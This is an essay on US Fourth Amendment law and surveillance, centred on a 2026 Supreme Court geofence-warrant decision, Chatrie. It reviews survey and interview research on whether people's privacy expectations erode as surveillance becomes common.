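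Alito's dissent first argued that the Court should not have taken the case, because Google had since moved location data onto users' phones and Chatrie would almost certainly lose anyway under the good-faith rule. Justice Clarence Thomas joined this part. On the merits, Alito argued that Chatrie had voluntarily given Google his location in return for a service, much as Mitch Miller had given his bank his checks. He thought *Carpenter* did not help Chatrie because the police had obtained only two hours of data, the geofence centered on a public place, and the service was optional. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined Alito on the merits and wrote separately that she did not object to *Carpenter* but did not think it protected public movements that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed.

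Alito's best argument concerned bank cards. They are arguably as indispensable as phones, and a modern bank statement can reveal psychiatric treatment and political donations. Yet *Miller* still lets the government obtain bank records without a warrant. Kagan repeated Roberts's distinction in *Carpenter* between exhaustive location records and limited bank records. "Limited" fairly described the handful of checks and deposit slips in a 1970s investigation, but it does not describe the records of someone who now pays for everything by card.

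### Why ubiquity cut the other way

Routine flight weakened the claim to privacy in a backyard in the aerial cases, while the spread of phones strengthened the claim to privacy in location records in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*. Ubiquity had opposite effects partly because different things had become common.

| Case | What was common | Could an ordinary person have observed the same thing? | Search? |
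|---|---|---|---|
| *Ciraolo* (1986) | Air travel | Yes, from a passing plane | No |
| *Knotts* (1983) | Driving on public roads | Yes, by following the car | No |
| *Smith* (1979) | Telephones | No, only the phone company had the numbers | No |
| *Carpenter* (2018) | Cell phones | No, only the carriers had the records | Yes |
| *Chatrie* (2026) | Smartphones | No, only Google had the records | Yes |

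*Ciraolo* involved a common way of looking at other people, since any passenger on a plane can glance down at a stranger's yard. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* involved a common device that people carry for their own purposes, and owning a phone does not let someone find out from Google who was near a credit union last month. As phones spread, the police became able to learn far more about people, but the public gained no similar power that might have made such surveillance seem ordinary.

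This cannot be the whole explanation, because in *Smith* too, only the company had the records. In a post for TeachPrivacy (2026), his privacy training company, George Washington University law professor Daniel Solove makes an objection much like the one in Marshall's dissent. He notes that phones and banks were already indispensable in the 1970s, and that customers were not freely sharing their data with them either. Indispensability therefore seems to support protection only when the records also reveal a great deal about a person's life.

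The point of comparison probably matters most. The majority in *Ciraolo* compared the police with the air travelers of 1986, while the majorities in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* compared them with earlier officers who had no location records. By the second comparison, the more a technology adds to police power, the stronger the case for a warrant.

A Baltimore case supports this explanation, because the court ruled for privacy even though the police used aircraft. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the federal appeals court for Maryland and Virginia considered a program in which planes photographed most of the city during the day and police could trace movements afterward. The court relied on *Carpenter* and found that using these images to track people was a search. The vantage point was as public as in *Ciraolo*, but the police had an archive of a whole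 city's movements instead of a glimpse of one yard. The vote was 8–7, so not all judges find this distinction obvious.

### How far the third-party doctrine has shrunk

Solove finds three new limits on the third-party doctrine in *Chatrie*. The doctrine may not apply when records exhaustively chronicle someone's life, when sharing them is an indispensable part of daily life, or when people regard the data as their own. He thinks these exceptions could leave very little for the doctrine to cover. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls the decision "narrow and incremental" and notes that the Court never fully explained why bank records and dialed numbers remain unprotected.

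Both readings have some support. The Court did not overrule *Miller* or *Smith*, and its holding covers only location records. But Roberts had also called *Carpenter* narrow, and eight years later the Court extended it to periods far shorter than seven days. Alito predicted that the new ruling's limits would fade just as quickly and asked whether police would soon need a warrant for Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments. In his account, each new protection makes the next one easier to justify.

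### Equilibrium adjustment

Orin Kerr's 2011 *Harvard Law Review* article, *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, offers a general explanation for such shifts. Kerr argues that judges try to preserve a rough balance of power between the police and the people they investigate. Courts tighten the rules when a new technology makes evidence much easier for the government to obtain, and loosen them when it makes crime easier to commit or conceal. In 1925, for example, the Supreme Court held that police could search a car without a warrant if they had good reason to think it contained contraband, because the driver could be gone before a judge issued one.

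The theory explains the tracking cases fairly well. The beeper in *Knotts* helped officers do what they could nearly have done by eye, so the old rule could stay. GPS made a month of tracking almost free, and tower records let police trace past movements, so the rules had to tighten. Kerr has also defended the third-party doctrine on similar grounds. A criminal with a telephone can arrange from home what once required a trip in public view, and giving the police the dialed numbers restores some of what they would have seen.

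*Chatrie* is harder because the answer depends on how we describe the power police had before. Gorsuch asked why an hour or two of digital tracking should invade privacy when an officer could tail someone for the same time without a search. On that description, Location History adds little to police power. But the police in Midlothian had nobody to tail. They applied for the warrant 25 days after the robbery, and in the past they could only have questioned witnesses. This second description fits the facts better, and it makes the increase in police power look enormous. Anyone applying the theory also has to count how phones help criminals, since police suggested in the warrant application that the robber might have been talking to an accomplice.

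The aerial cases fit the theory of equilibrium adjustment poorly. Planes gave police a new view over fences, and a court trying to restore the old balance would have required a warrant. The majority in *Ciraolo* instead accepted the new view as a normal part of life. So judges often make this kind of adjustment, but nothing compels them to.

The main objection is that somebody has to choose the baseline. Kerr starts from an imaginary "Year Zero", in which there are no special tools for committing crimes or solving them, but real cases require a real comparison. Kagan used two very different baselines, quoting the founding-era standard from *Kyllo* and also relying on what police could do before the digital age. American cities had no modern police forces in 1791, whereas police in the 1970s already had wiretaps, helicopters and patrol cars.

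Even if judges agree on which date to look back to, that may not settle a case. Alito also looked to the past, imagining a travel agency that kept a detailed record of Chatrie's road trips. He argued that for the country's first century, a court order to produce such a record would not have been a search. Kagan was trying to preserve an old level of privacy, and Alito an old legal rule. It is impossible to do both when technology changes what the rule permits. *Judicial Conservatives Mostly AWOL in Chatrie*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, criticizes Alito for letting past practice decide the question. It argues that judges should preserve the meaning of "papers and effects" and apply those words to modern contracts and technology.

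A baseline can also drift, since a judge in 2040 might regard 2020 as normal, a year in which police sent Google more than 11,000 geofence warrants. If a company then stopped keeping location data, that would upset the balance under Kerr's theory and support giving police some new power in return. A defender of Kerr could reply that judges inherit their baseline from precedent and do not pick a new year each time. That makes the baseline more stable, but it also preserves any loss of privacy that earlier courts allowed, including the loss of privacy from above in a fenced yard.

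### What remains open

The Supreme Court did not decide whether the warrant in *Chatrie* was valid. A warrant must rest on probable cause and specify what the police may search. Chatrie argued that Google had to search all its Location History accounts to find the few phones inside the circle, which he compared to searching every safe deposit box in a bank. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi had already held that geofence warrants are always unconstitutional, and that ruling survives, according to Just Security. If the ruling is right, the same reasoning could forbid police from asking a search engine who looked up a particular poison before a murder.

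These questions still matter after Google changed how it stores location data, because other companies collect it too. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) gives the example of Starbucks, whose apps collect customers' precise locations under a privacy notice that sets no specific limit on how long the company may keep them. Police would now normally need a valid warrant to demand those records.

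But police may be able to buy similar records instead. *Chatrie* concerned data that the government compelled a company to hand over, and Just Security notes that the case did not settle whether agencies can buy location data from brokers. Such sales could weaken the distinction between phone tracking and observation from planes. If anyone can buy a record of where people have been, the government can argue, as in *Ciraolo*, that it has only observed what any member of the public could.

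Fixed license-plate readers photograph passing cars and log the time and place. A large network of them can reconstruct a driver's past movements much as Location History can, but each camera records only a public road, where drivers had no protection under *Knotts*. In *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020), the highest court of Massachusetts held that police use of four readers on the two bridges to Cape Cod was not a search, but said that using enough cameras in enough places would be.

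*Chatrie* may make that compromise harder to defend. Kagan wrote that Fourth Amendment protection applies even before an intrusion "goes too far", while the Massachusetts court's approach depends on how far the network extends. A court that took Kagan literally might have to either treat a single plate reader as a search or never treat a network as one. It could avoid that choice by asking whether the police had access to an archive of people's movements, which was Kagan's main concern, but it would still have to decide how many cameras make an archive.

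### How much a warrant protects

If most warrants are a formality, requiring one for location data changes less than it seems to, and a study cited by TeachPrivacy gives some reason for concern. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analyzed about 33,500 applications that Utah police submitted electronically between March 2017 and January 2020. Excluding applications that officers withdrew, judges approved 93% on the first submission and 98% eventually. The median review, from when a judge opened an application to when the judge decided it, took three minutes and three seconds. Judges approved about one in ten of the successful applications in under a minute. The length of an application had almost no correlation with its review time.

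The Utah judiciary disputes these findings. It told KSL NewsRadio (*Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions*, 2026) that it had warned of errors in the data almost a year before publication, and that reviews took about 12 minutes on average by its own figures. That average may conflict less with the study's median than it appears to, because a few very long reviews can pull an average far above the median. In the study's own data, the average was about nine minutes even after the researchers removed the most extreme cases.

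A high approval rate also does not prove that judges are careless, since officers may learn what judges require and apply only when they have it. De Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how many applications deserved approval. Their sample covers every kind of warrant in one state, including routine blood tests for suspected drunk drivers, so it does not show how judges handle geofence warrants. The differences between judges are more informative. Some approved nearly everything, while others in the same district approved less than 80%, and several officers told the researchers that they sometimes waited for a more favorable judge to come on duty.

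The warrant requirement still has some value when review is quick, because an officer has to swear to the reasons for a search and leave a record that a defendant can challenge. In *Chatrie*, though, the magistrate did little to narrow the search. According to Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's concurrence, the police at first wanted expanded data and account information for all 19 users, and nothing in the warrant stopped them. They settled for data on fewer users because Google insisted.

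## Whether people's stated expectations of privacy have fallen

Researchers have surveyed the public about police surveillance since at least the early 1990s, and their surveys can test whether people expect less privacy once surveillance becomes lawful or common. Most of the stated expectations of privacy have stayed level or risen, though a few have fallen. However, the surveys rarely measure exactly what the law means by an expectation of privacy.

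In *Reasonable Expectations of Privacy and Autonomy in Fourth Amendment Cases*, Slobogin and Schumacher (1993) had people rate police methods for intrusiveness from 0 to 100. In *Katz's Imperfect Circle*, Jacobi and Jaeger (2024) repeated part of the survey thirty years later and compared the old and new averages. In 1993, reading someone's diary scored 85.6 and inspecting the outside of a car in public scored 19.5. Looking through bank records scored 71.6, almost the same as following someone to a urinal and listening (72.5). The Supreme Court had denied constitutional protection to bank records in *Miller* 17 years earlier, but the public evidently still did not share its view.

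A rating like this measures how bad an intrusion seems, not whether people expect it to happen or think it is legal. Someone who finds a search of bank records very intrusive may still assume that the police do it all the time. The ratings also varied widely. Tailing a pedestrian in a police car averaged 32.7 on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 39.9, which means many people hardly minded and a fair number minded very much.

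### Before and after a famous ruling

If court rulings shape people's expectations of privacy, a widely reported ruling should change them. Kugler and Strahilevitz (2017) tested this in *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity*, using *Riley v. California* (unrelated to the helicopter case *Florida v. Riley*). On June 25, 2014, the Supreme Court held unanimously that police normally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. The ruling surprised lawyers because federal appeals courts had frequently allowed such searches without a warrant. NBC and CBS led their evening broadcasts with it.

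Kugler and Strahilevitz surveyed 700 adult citizens two weeks before the decision, 751 a week after it, 1,399 a year later and 1,294 the year after that. A survey firm recruited each sample to resemble the country in age, sex and race. Respondents imagined a person arrested for cocaine possession or attempted murder, then considered eight searches of that person's phone and eight physical searches. For each search, they said whether the person should reasonably expect the police to do it and whether the police could do it without a warrant. Separate questions covered other kinds of surveillance. Scores below run from 1 to 5, and higher scores mean people expected more privacy.

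| | Two weeks before | One week after | One year after | Two years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone searches: expectation of privacy | 2.79 | 3.00 | 2.74 | 2.78 |
| Phone searches: share thought to need a warrant | 66% | 72% | 66% | 65% |
| Physical searches: expectation of privacy | 2.31 | 2.41 | 2.34 | 2.40 |
| Police switching on a laptop's webcam | 4.03 | 4.02 | 3.87 | 3.75 |
| Facial recognition at a public sporting event | 2.67 | 2.69 | 2.56 | 2.47 |

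The ruling slightly raised expectations of privacy in phones, and the whole increase came from the 40% of respondents who said they had heard of the ruling. A year later the increase had disappeared, even among people who still said they knew of the case. Expectations about physical searches did not change significantly at any point.

Before the ruling, people thought that about two-thirds of the phone searches required a warrant, although many courts then said otherwise. Yet their expectation score was a little below the midpoint of 3, so on average they leaned toward thinking that the police would look anyway. They seem to have kept their predictions separate from their beliefs about the law. The type of crime also affected what they expected the police to do, but not whether they thought a warrant was necessary.

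*Riley* gave people more privacy, but the feared loop requires them to get used to less. Kugler and Strahilevitz acknowledge that the public might respond differently to a loss, but their best guess is that it would not. That guess is open to doubt, because a loss of privacy can be much more noticeable in daily life. Someone who gains a right against phone searches may never need it, whereas a frequent flyer goes through security on every trip. The closest American precedent Kugler and Strahilevitz found for a government suddenly announcing a new kind of routine search was airport baggage screening in 1973, when most Americans could not afford to fly regularly.

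Some of the other scores did fall. Expectations about webcams and facial recognition dropped by 0.2 to 0.3 points over two years, and expectations about police getting emails from an internet provider fell from 3.26 a week after the ruling to 3.07 two years later. Kugler and Strahilevitz point out that *Riley* cannot explain these declines, which went in the opposite direction from the ruling and came too late. But slow declines are roughly what erosion would look like. Another possible explanation is that Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance, which began a year before the first survey, had made the early scores unusually high. The decline was not general, since expectations about GPS tracking of cars and about cell-tower records barely moved.

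### Six kinds of circularity

Jacobi and Jaeger argue that critics of the *Katz* test have run several different problems together. They identify six, which fall into pairs.

| Who drives it | How it would work | Effect on privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | They mistake their own expectations for society's | Depends on the judge |
| Judges | Their rulings shape the expectations that they claim to report | Depends on the ruling |
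| Government | It intrudes more, and the public learns to expect less | Too little protection |
| Government | It takes advantage of groups that already expect less | Too little protection |
| Past rulings | They stifle the development of new police technology | Too much protection |
| Past rulings | They keep police from using technology that has become common | Too much protection |

Jacobi and Jaeger describe the opposite of erosion, which they call ossification. If a court bars the police from using a device, people may never get used to police using it, and their continued discomfort then seems to justify the ban.

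To find out which of these problems occur, they asked 118 American adults in 2023 to rate 20 police methods, 15 of them from the 1993 survey. The participants came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. The figures here come from slides Jacobi and Jaeger presented in January 2024, a little over a year before the article appeared.

| Police method | 1993 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
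| Reading a personal diary | 85.6 | 91.3 |
| Searching a bedroom | 85.2 | 87.3 |
| Looking through bank records | 71.6 | 86.4 |
| Obtaining a voiceprint | 48.2 | 70.8 |
| Watching someone in a yard through binoculars | 68.6 | 66.8 |
| Stopping drivers at a roadblock to look inside | 37.1 | 59.5 |
| Tailing a pedestrian in a police car | 32.7 | 58.5 |
| Going through garbage in opaque bags | 45.0 | 57.7 |
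| Questioning someone on a sidewalk for ten minutes | 69.5 | 46.4 |
| Inspecting the outside of a car in public | 19.5 | 36.0 |

Twelve of the 15 ratings went up, and the average rose from about 59 to about 69. Bank records now score almost as high as a bedroom. In the numerical model described earlier, a score of 80 would have fallen to about 3 after thirty years of 10% annual declines.

Street questioning is the one clear exception. Its intrusiveness rating fell by 23 points, moving it from fifth to fourteenth among the 15 methods. Jacobi and Jaeger suggest two explanations. One is *Terry v. Ohio*, the Supreme Court decision that allows police to stop people briefly on reasonable suspicion. This seems unlikely, since the Court decided *Terry* in 1968, 25 years before the first survey. The other is that years of highly publicized stop-and-frisk policing have made the public used to such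 stops. This is more plausible, but familiarity cannot fully explain the drop, because roadblocks and police cars tailing pedestrians are also visible on the street, and people rated both as much more intrusive in 2023 than in 1993.

### How much the comparison can bear

The rise in the ratings may not be real. The 2023 participants were recruited from an online marketplace, which was not possible in 1993, and people who do paid online tasks might rate almost everything higher. Even looking at the outside of a parked car was rated nearly twice as intrusive in 2023 as in 1993. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review of survey methods, describes a test in which some results from online crowdworkers matched those from a nationally representative panel and others did not. If the 2023 participants gave ratings about ten points higher for reasons unrelated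 to privacy, the small rises for diaries and bedrooms could hide real declines. But nine of the 15 ratings rose by more than ten points, so those would still show an increase after subtracting that difference.

A general tendency to give high numbers would not change the order of the ratings, so the order is harder to explain away. It stayed much the same between the two surveys, with a correlation of 0.77. Street questioning is still an exception on this measure, and its fall looks larger if the other ratings were inflated.

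The evidence for ossification is weaker. Participants rated the five new methods as more intrusive on average than the 15 old ones, by about 75 to 69, and Jacobi and Jaeger take this as a sign that people are especially wary of new technology. But the highest-rated of the five, at 89.0, was a small electronic bug on someone's office desk, and eavesdropping devices are at least as old as the *Katz* test. Without the bug, the other four average about 71, so much of the difference depends on one example. Smart glasses that identify a person by facial recognition scored only 60.9.

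The evidence better supports the idea that judges mistake their own expectations for society's. The public's ratings did not correlate significantly with Supreme Court precedent. For example, a drone with a camera 400 yards above a backyard scored 80.6, though the Court found no search when a helicopter flew over a greenhouse at 400 feet. *Why Courts Fail to Protect Privacy*, by Bernard Chao and colleagues, also reports a gap between courts and the public, using a much larger sample of 1,200 people and 18 police practices.

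### Polls that repeat their questions

Opinion polls on government surveillance have larger samples, and their results have mostly shifted toward opposition. *Opposition to U.S. government surveillance grows* (2021), from the Associated Press and NORC's joint polling center, AP-NORC, compared answers from 2011 and 2021 about warrantless monitoring to guard against threats to the United States. Support for listening to phone calls made abroad fell from 49% to 28%, as the Daily Caller News Foundation reported, and support for reading emails between people in the United States fell from 30% to 17%. Opposition to reading foreign emails rose from 30% to 46%, according to S.T.O.P. (2021), a New York privacy group.

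These polls asked which policies people favored, and that can change even if people value privacy as much as before. The 2011 poll came ten years after the September 11 attacks, and fear of terrorism had probably faded by 2021. Party politics may have mattered too. SecurityWeek reported that in 2023, 44% of Republicans thought it was sometimes necessary to sacrifice rights to prevent terrorism, down from 69% in 2011. So the polls are good evidence that Americans did not simply get used to mass surveillance, but weak evidence that their standards of privacy became stricter.

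The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed people in Britain about AI in 2022/23 and again in 2024/25. Both waves used random samples, although the first left out Northern Ireland, according to Modhvadia, in *How do people feel about AI*. The research agency NatCen reports that concern rose between the waves about five of the six uses of AI that both covered. It rose most for AI that assesses eligibility for welfare, from 44% to 59%. Perceptions of the benefits stayed about the same for most uses, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025).

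Several of these uses, such as loan decisions and cancer screening, have little to do with watching people. Police facial recognition is the most relevant, and people still thought its benefits outweighed their concerns. In the second wave, 39% of respondents were concerned about it, compared with 57% of Black respondents and 52% of Asian respondents, so "society" may not have a single expectation of privacy for a court to recognize.

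Comparing surveys that asked different questions can make acceptance seem to grow. The UK government's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* cites two surveys by the Ada Lovelace Institute. In 2019, around 70% of people supported police use of facial recognition in criminal investigations, and in 2025, 91% thought it was beneficial for policing. But someone can see a benefit in a technology while worrying about it or wanting limits on it. Wording mattered a great deal even within the 2019 research. Only 49% supported using facial recognition in day-to-day policing with appropriate safeguards, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *British public want restrictions on the use of facial recognition technology*.

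A survey for the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, gives more support to the erosion thesis. The ICO found that people were most comfortable with biometric technologies they already knew, such as phone unlocking and airport passport checks. Participants in its focus groups linked this comfort to everyday use. But a survey taken at one time cannot show whether familiarity made people comfortable or whether they were quicker to adopt technologies they were already comfortable with. Unlocking one's own phone is also very different from being identified by a stranger's camera.

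AI agents that read their users' screens and messages are too new to have a comparable series of surveys. Anyone who wants to know in 2035 whether people have lowered their privacy standards for such agents will need survey responses from about now as a baseline.

### What people think other people expect

The most worrying result for privacy comes from an experiment that Jacobi and Jaeger ran with the same 118 people. Each participant rated eight cases in which police obtained information stored by a new technology, from 0 (clearly no expectation of privacy) to 100 (a clear expectation). Each case came with a statement that 23%, 51%, 74% or 89% of other people believed there was a reasonable expectation of privacy in that information. The share was given either as a number or in words such as "a supermajority".

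Participants gave higher ratings when they read that a majority expected privacy than when they read that only 23% did. Neither the size of the majority nor the choice between numbers and words made a detectable difference. Jacobi and Jaeger (2025) conclude that people's beliefs about privacy are "highly influenced by data about what others think", but they found little sign that legal precedent or government action influences those beliefs.

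So expectations of privacy could erode even if courts did nothing to weaken them. Suppose most households on a street dislike doorbell cameras that film the sidewalk, but nobody says so. As the cameras spread, each household concludes that the others don't mind and begins to think its own objection is unreasonable. Psychologists call the initial mistake pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly believe that the others don't.

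The experiment tested only the last step of this explanation. Participants learned what other people believed, whereas residents of the street see only what their neighbors have bought. There is some evidence that customs have a similar influence. Jaeger (2026), in a summary of his publications, describes earlier experiments on negligence law in which people judged whether someone's conduct was reasonable. Information about what the community usually did affected their judgments more than information about whether a precaution was worth its cost. But those experiments were not about privacy, and participants did not have to infer approval from the spread of a device.

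Every participant in the privacy experiment received some figure, so it is also unclear whether hearing about a majority raised expectations, hearing about a minority lowered them, or both. Expectations would erode this way only if hearing about a minority lowers them. If the effect really depends on whether people think they are in the majority, expectations might hold steady for years and then drop quickly, instead of falling a little each year as in the numerical model. But with 118 participants, the experiment could easily have missed smaller differences between people told about majorities of different sizes.

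The bigger doubt is whether the effect lasts. Kugler and Strahilevitz ended their later surveys by telling respondents what the Court had decided in *Riley* and then asking again about phone searches. Among people who had not heard of the case, the expectation score rose from 2.83 to 3.67, four times as much as it had risen after the ruling itself. They warn that people tend to repeat information a survey has just given them. Jacobi and Jaeger's participants also answered right after receiving the information, and they probably had no settled opinions about the unfamiliar technologies in the questions. A casual remark in the news about what most people think would presumably have a weaker effect, although people may hear such remarks many times.

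Some of those remarks come from companies with an interest in the answer. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) quotes Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, saying that the social norm is "just something that has evolved over time". It responds that, according to several studies, young people do care about privacy. It adds that even if teenagers cared less, this would not prove norms had changed, since many people have different habits 10 or 20 years later. But if the experiment is right, people who believe Zuckerberg may come to expect less privacy even if he was wrong.

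This also complicates Jacobi and Jaeger's own proposal that courts rely on surveys instead of judges' intuitions. A court that announced that 60% of Americans expect privacy in some kind of record would give the public the kind of information that changed answers in the experiment, and more than 60% might say so in the next survey. Surveys would still be a better guide than one judge's guess about the public, especially if researchers had asked the same questions before the issue reached the courts.

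### Following the same people

All the surveys above that measured change over time questioned different people each time, so they can show whether the average moved but not whether individuals changed their minds. Opposite changes could cancel out. The surveys may also undercount people who care a great deal about privacy, because they are more likely to refuse to answer questions about it, as *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* points out.

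*From Neglect to Resignation* (2026) interviewed the same smartphone users in several waves and compared their answers over time. At first, some participants saw data collection as a condition of using a phone and paid little attention to what happened to their data. Some later concluded that permissions, privacy settings and using the phone less had become largely ineffective. They then lowered their expectations, accepted data collection within limits or stopped trying to control it. Participants' later memories did not always match what they had said in earlier interviews, so asking people only once how their views have changed can be unreliable.

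These interviews are evidence that individuals' expectations can fall, but not of how common this is in the population. They also describe a decline that the intrusiveness ratings could miss. Someone who has given up on privacy settings may rate a search of their phone as just as intrusive as before, because they still object to it even though they no longer believe they can prevent it. That person has lost some protection if a court reads "reasonable expectation" as a prediction of what will happen, but not if it reads the phrase as a standard for what should happen.

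## How tolerance grows through small steps

People can object to being watched and still put up with it, so surveillance can spread even while they rate it as more intrusive, as they mostly did in the surveys above. They may tolerate more because they get used to it or because they give up. Each change may also be too small to fight, or existing equipment may make the next use cheap. In some cases, refusing starts to cost money. People's behavior can look the same in all these cases, but what would stop it depends on the cause.

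### Getting used to it

In psychology, habituation means responding less to something because it keeps recurring without consequences. If people habituate to surveillance, a camera should bother them less in the sixth month than in the first, even though it records just as much.

The Helsinki Privacy Experiment comes closest to a direct test. *Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home* (Oulasvirta, Pihlajamaa and colleagues, 2012) describes how researchers put video cameras and microphones in ten volunteer households and logged their use of computers, smartphones, televisions and store loyalty cards. The twelve participants filled in monthly questionnaires about stress and gave interviews after six and twelve months. All but one said the system caused them annoyance, concern, anxiety or anger, according to a press release, *Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized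 surveillance* (2012). The researchers were surprised that computer logging disturbed people as much as the cameras did.

Participants' reactions leveled off after about three months. Ten of the twelve said they had got used to the lack of privacy, The Baltimore Times reported, and Oulasvirta and colleagues concluded that people can become accustomed to surveillance even if they oppose it. But almost all the participants also changed their behavior, some by hiding activities from the sensors and others by doing them outside the home. The researchers attribute the leveling-off to these changes. Someone who no longer undresses in front of the camera may feel calmer because it records less, and may still mind being filmed naked.

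This kind of tolerance is fragile. An unexpected social event could upset the new routines. One household quit at six months, well after reactions had generally leveled off, because the loss of privacy had become unbearable. The participants had volunteered through an internet advertisement, so they were probably more relaxed about surveillance than most people.

Tolerance can also carry over from one device to another. Perry and Ammari (2026), in *Normalized Surveillance in the Datafied Car*, interviewed 16 Americans who regularly used automated driving features, 12 of them in Teslas. Most justified the car's data collection by comparing it with phones and online services. One driver, a privacy researcher, said her phone "goes even more places with me" and was full of apps that collected data on her. Another had shopped online for years and assumed all his information was already out there.

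By this reasoning, people accept a new device if it seems no worse than what they already live with, and that device then becomes part of the comparison for the next one. The standard can therefore slip without anyone deciding to lower it. Drivers also made these comparisons loosely. One thought Tesla knew far more about him than Google did, and noted that he could switch off location sharing on his phone but not in his car, yet he was unconcerned. Others defended the camera that watches the driver by explaining why a self-driving car has to see the road.

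The drivers generally accepted that the manufacturer collected data but worried about it sharing the data with others. In Nissenbaum's terms, they had become relaxed about the type of information but not about the recipient. Some may have tolerated more than they realized. Only one managed to obtain her car's log. It recorded every door opening and her speed second by second, which was more detail than she had expected.

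These interviews cannot show that anyone became more tolerant over time. People who refuse to have a camera in the car were also unlikely to be in the sample, since 10 of the 16 drivers used Tesla's "Full Self-Driving Beta" software, which required an in-car camera. Perry and Ammari acknowledge that some drivers may have made an informed choice to trade their data for better software.

### Giving up

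Perry and Ammari mostly interpret the drivers' attitude as resignation rather than habituation. They take the idea from the communication scholars Nora Draper and Joseph Turow, who in 2019 described "digital resignation" as the condition of people who want to control their information but feel unable to. Their account is an alternative to the "privacy paradox", the idea that people are irrational when they say they value privacy and then give their data away. On Draper and Turow's account, doing nothing is reasonable if nothing a person can do will help. They also blame companies for encouraging this feeling of powerlessness through policies too complicated to follow, settings that control very little, and constant emphasis on convenience.

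Some of the drivers fit this description. One called the cabin camera "non-negotiable" for anyone who wanted Tesla's most advanced software. The privacy researcher said she was not very happy about that condition but accepted it. The smartphone users in *From Neglect to Resignation* had reached a similar point after concluding that their privacy settings did little.

A resigned driver and a habituated one may behave identically, but giving them an effective way to stop the recording should reveal the difference. If Tesla added a switch that stopped all recording in the cabin and left the software running, the resigned driver should use it, while the habituated driver probably wouldn't bother.

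One study comes close to this test because it covered the same people with and without control over the devices. He, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron*, interviewed 18 domestic workers in Britain, such as nannies and caregivers. The workers encountered AI cameras or smart speakers in their employers' homes and had smart devices in their own. Some of the employers' cameras could detect motion or a baby's crying, and workers feared that employers would use these alerts to judge how quickly they responded. One said the camera seemed to watch "what kind of person I am, not just what I do".

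Several workers felt unable to refuse a placement or challenge the cameras because they might lose their job, their visa or future work. Their contracts often mentioned only "CCTV" or "security systems", with no details about automated analysis or how long employers kept the footage. They resisted in small ways. One worker turned her back to the camera to send text messages, and another persuaded an employer to move a camera out of a bedroom.

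Several of them set stricter rules in their own homes than the ones they worked under. They turned off facial recognition, limited who could see the footage, or put stickers on the front door to warn passersby. One said that if she disliked how her employers watched her, she would not watch people in her own house the same way. Her values had not loosened, and seeing her employers share footage without notice had made her more careful.

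The best explanation for these workers' acceptance is that they lacked power. Habituation cannot easily explain it, and resignation explains only part of it, because a resigned phone user thinks resistance is useless, whereas many of these workers thought it was dangerous. They also had not developed what philosophers call adaptive preferences, in which people stop wanting what they cannot have.

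The comparison between work and home is imperfect because the employers' devices usually had more advanced AI features and, as He and colleagues warn, participants may have presented themselves as more careful at home than they were. Some workers also saw benefits in the cameras, for instance as evidence if a child's account of an incident differed from theirs. Still, the reason workers accept monitoring affects how easily a norm could recover. A secure right to refuse would immediately change the behavior of a nanny who stays quiet because she fears dismissal, but it would make little difference to one who has stopped minding.

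### Changes too small to fight

Even people who are free to object may not bother if each change is minor. Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan (2024), in *Privacy Nicks*, argue that this is how surveillance becomes normal. They define a "privacy nick" as a deployment of technology that makes people's information more widely known or used but carries little risk of immediate harm. They contrast it with a "chop", which carries a significant, immediate and unreasonable risk. Their main example of a chop is Clearview AI, a company that collected more than three billion face images from the internet and let police search them.

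One small step is the use of facial recognition at summer camps to find children in photos for their parents. The immediate risk is low, since parents already expect staff to watch the children closely. But once parents are used to facial recognition at camp, a school can more easily propose it too. Another small step is Apple's Face ID, which unlocks a phone by scanning its owner's face. Apple stores the face data in encrypted form on the phone, so nobody gets a database they can search. Even so, people get used to having their faces scanned many times a day.

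Hartzog and colleagues give three reasons why American law rarely stops nicks. Courts and regulators look for a serious harm, which a nick seldom causes by itself. They readily assume that people who click "agree" or walk down a public street have given up their objection. And they examine the direct effects of one act at a time, not the combined effects of many. Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator reviews only changes that raise people's exposure by more than 10 points on a 100-point scale. Ten changes of 8 points each would add 80 points without triggering a review.

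They conclude that courts cannot restore the old balance in the way Orin Kerr's theory of equilibrium adjustment describes, and that society is "on track to tolerate everything". This seems too strong, because there is little sign in the surveys that people's standards have collapsed, and courts can sometimes deal with small steps. In *Chatrie*, Justice Kagan refused to exempt short location searches partly because police could combine several of them. That approach works when one agency takes all the steps, but it would be much harder to apply to a doorbell company, a phone maker and a summer camp that each take one.

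The definition of a nick is also very broad. Hartzog and colleagues ask how far a deployment lowers the cost of surveillance, challenges norms, gives power to the watchers and affects many people. Scoring low on just one of these criteria may be enough to make it a nick. They count Amazon's Ring doorbells as nicks because people were already used to security cameras, even though the doorbells made filming much cheaper, helped the police and reached millions of homes. A definition this loose makes it hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. They also infer from Ring's rapid sales growth that few people were alarmed, but sales reflect the attitudes of buyers, not of the neighbors being filmed.

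People may not accept more when intrusions grow gradually. In *The Impact of Relative Standards on the Propensity to Disclose*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2011) varied the order of intrusive questions in a survey. People were especially likely to reveal information when the questions went from most to least intrusive, and less likely when the questions became more intrusive. The order changed how intrusive each question seemed. For example, a question about income may seem rude after one about favorite films but harmless after one about sexual fantasies.

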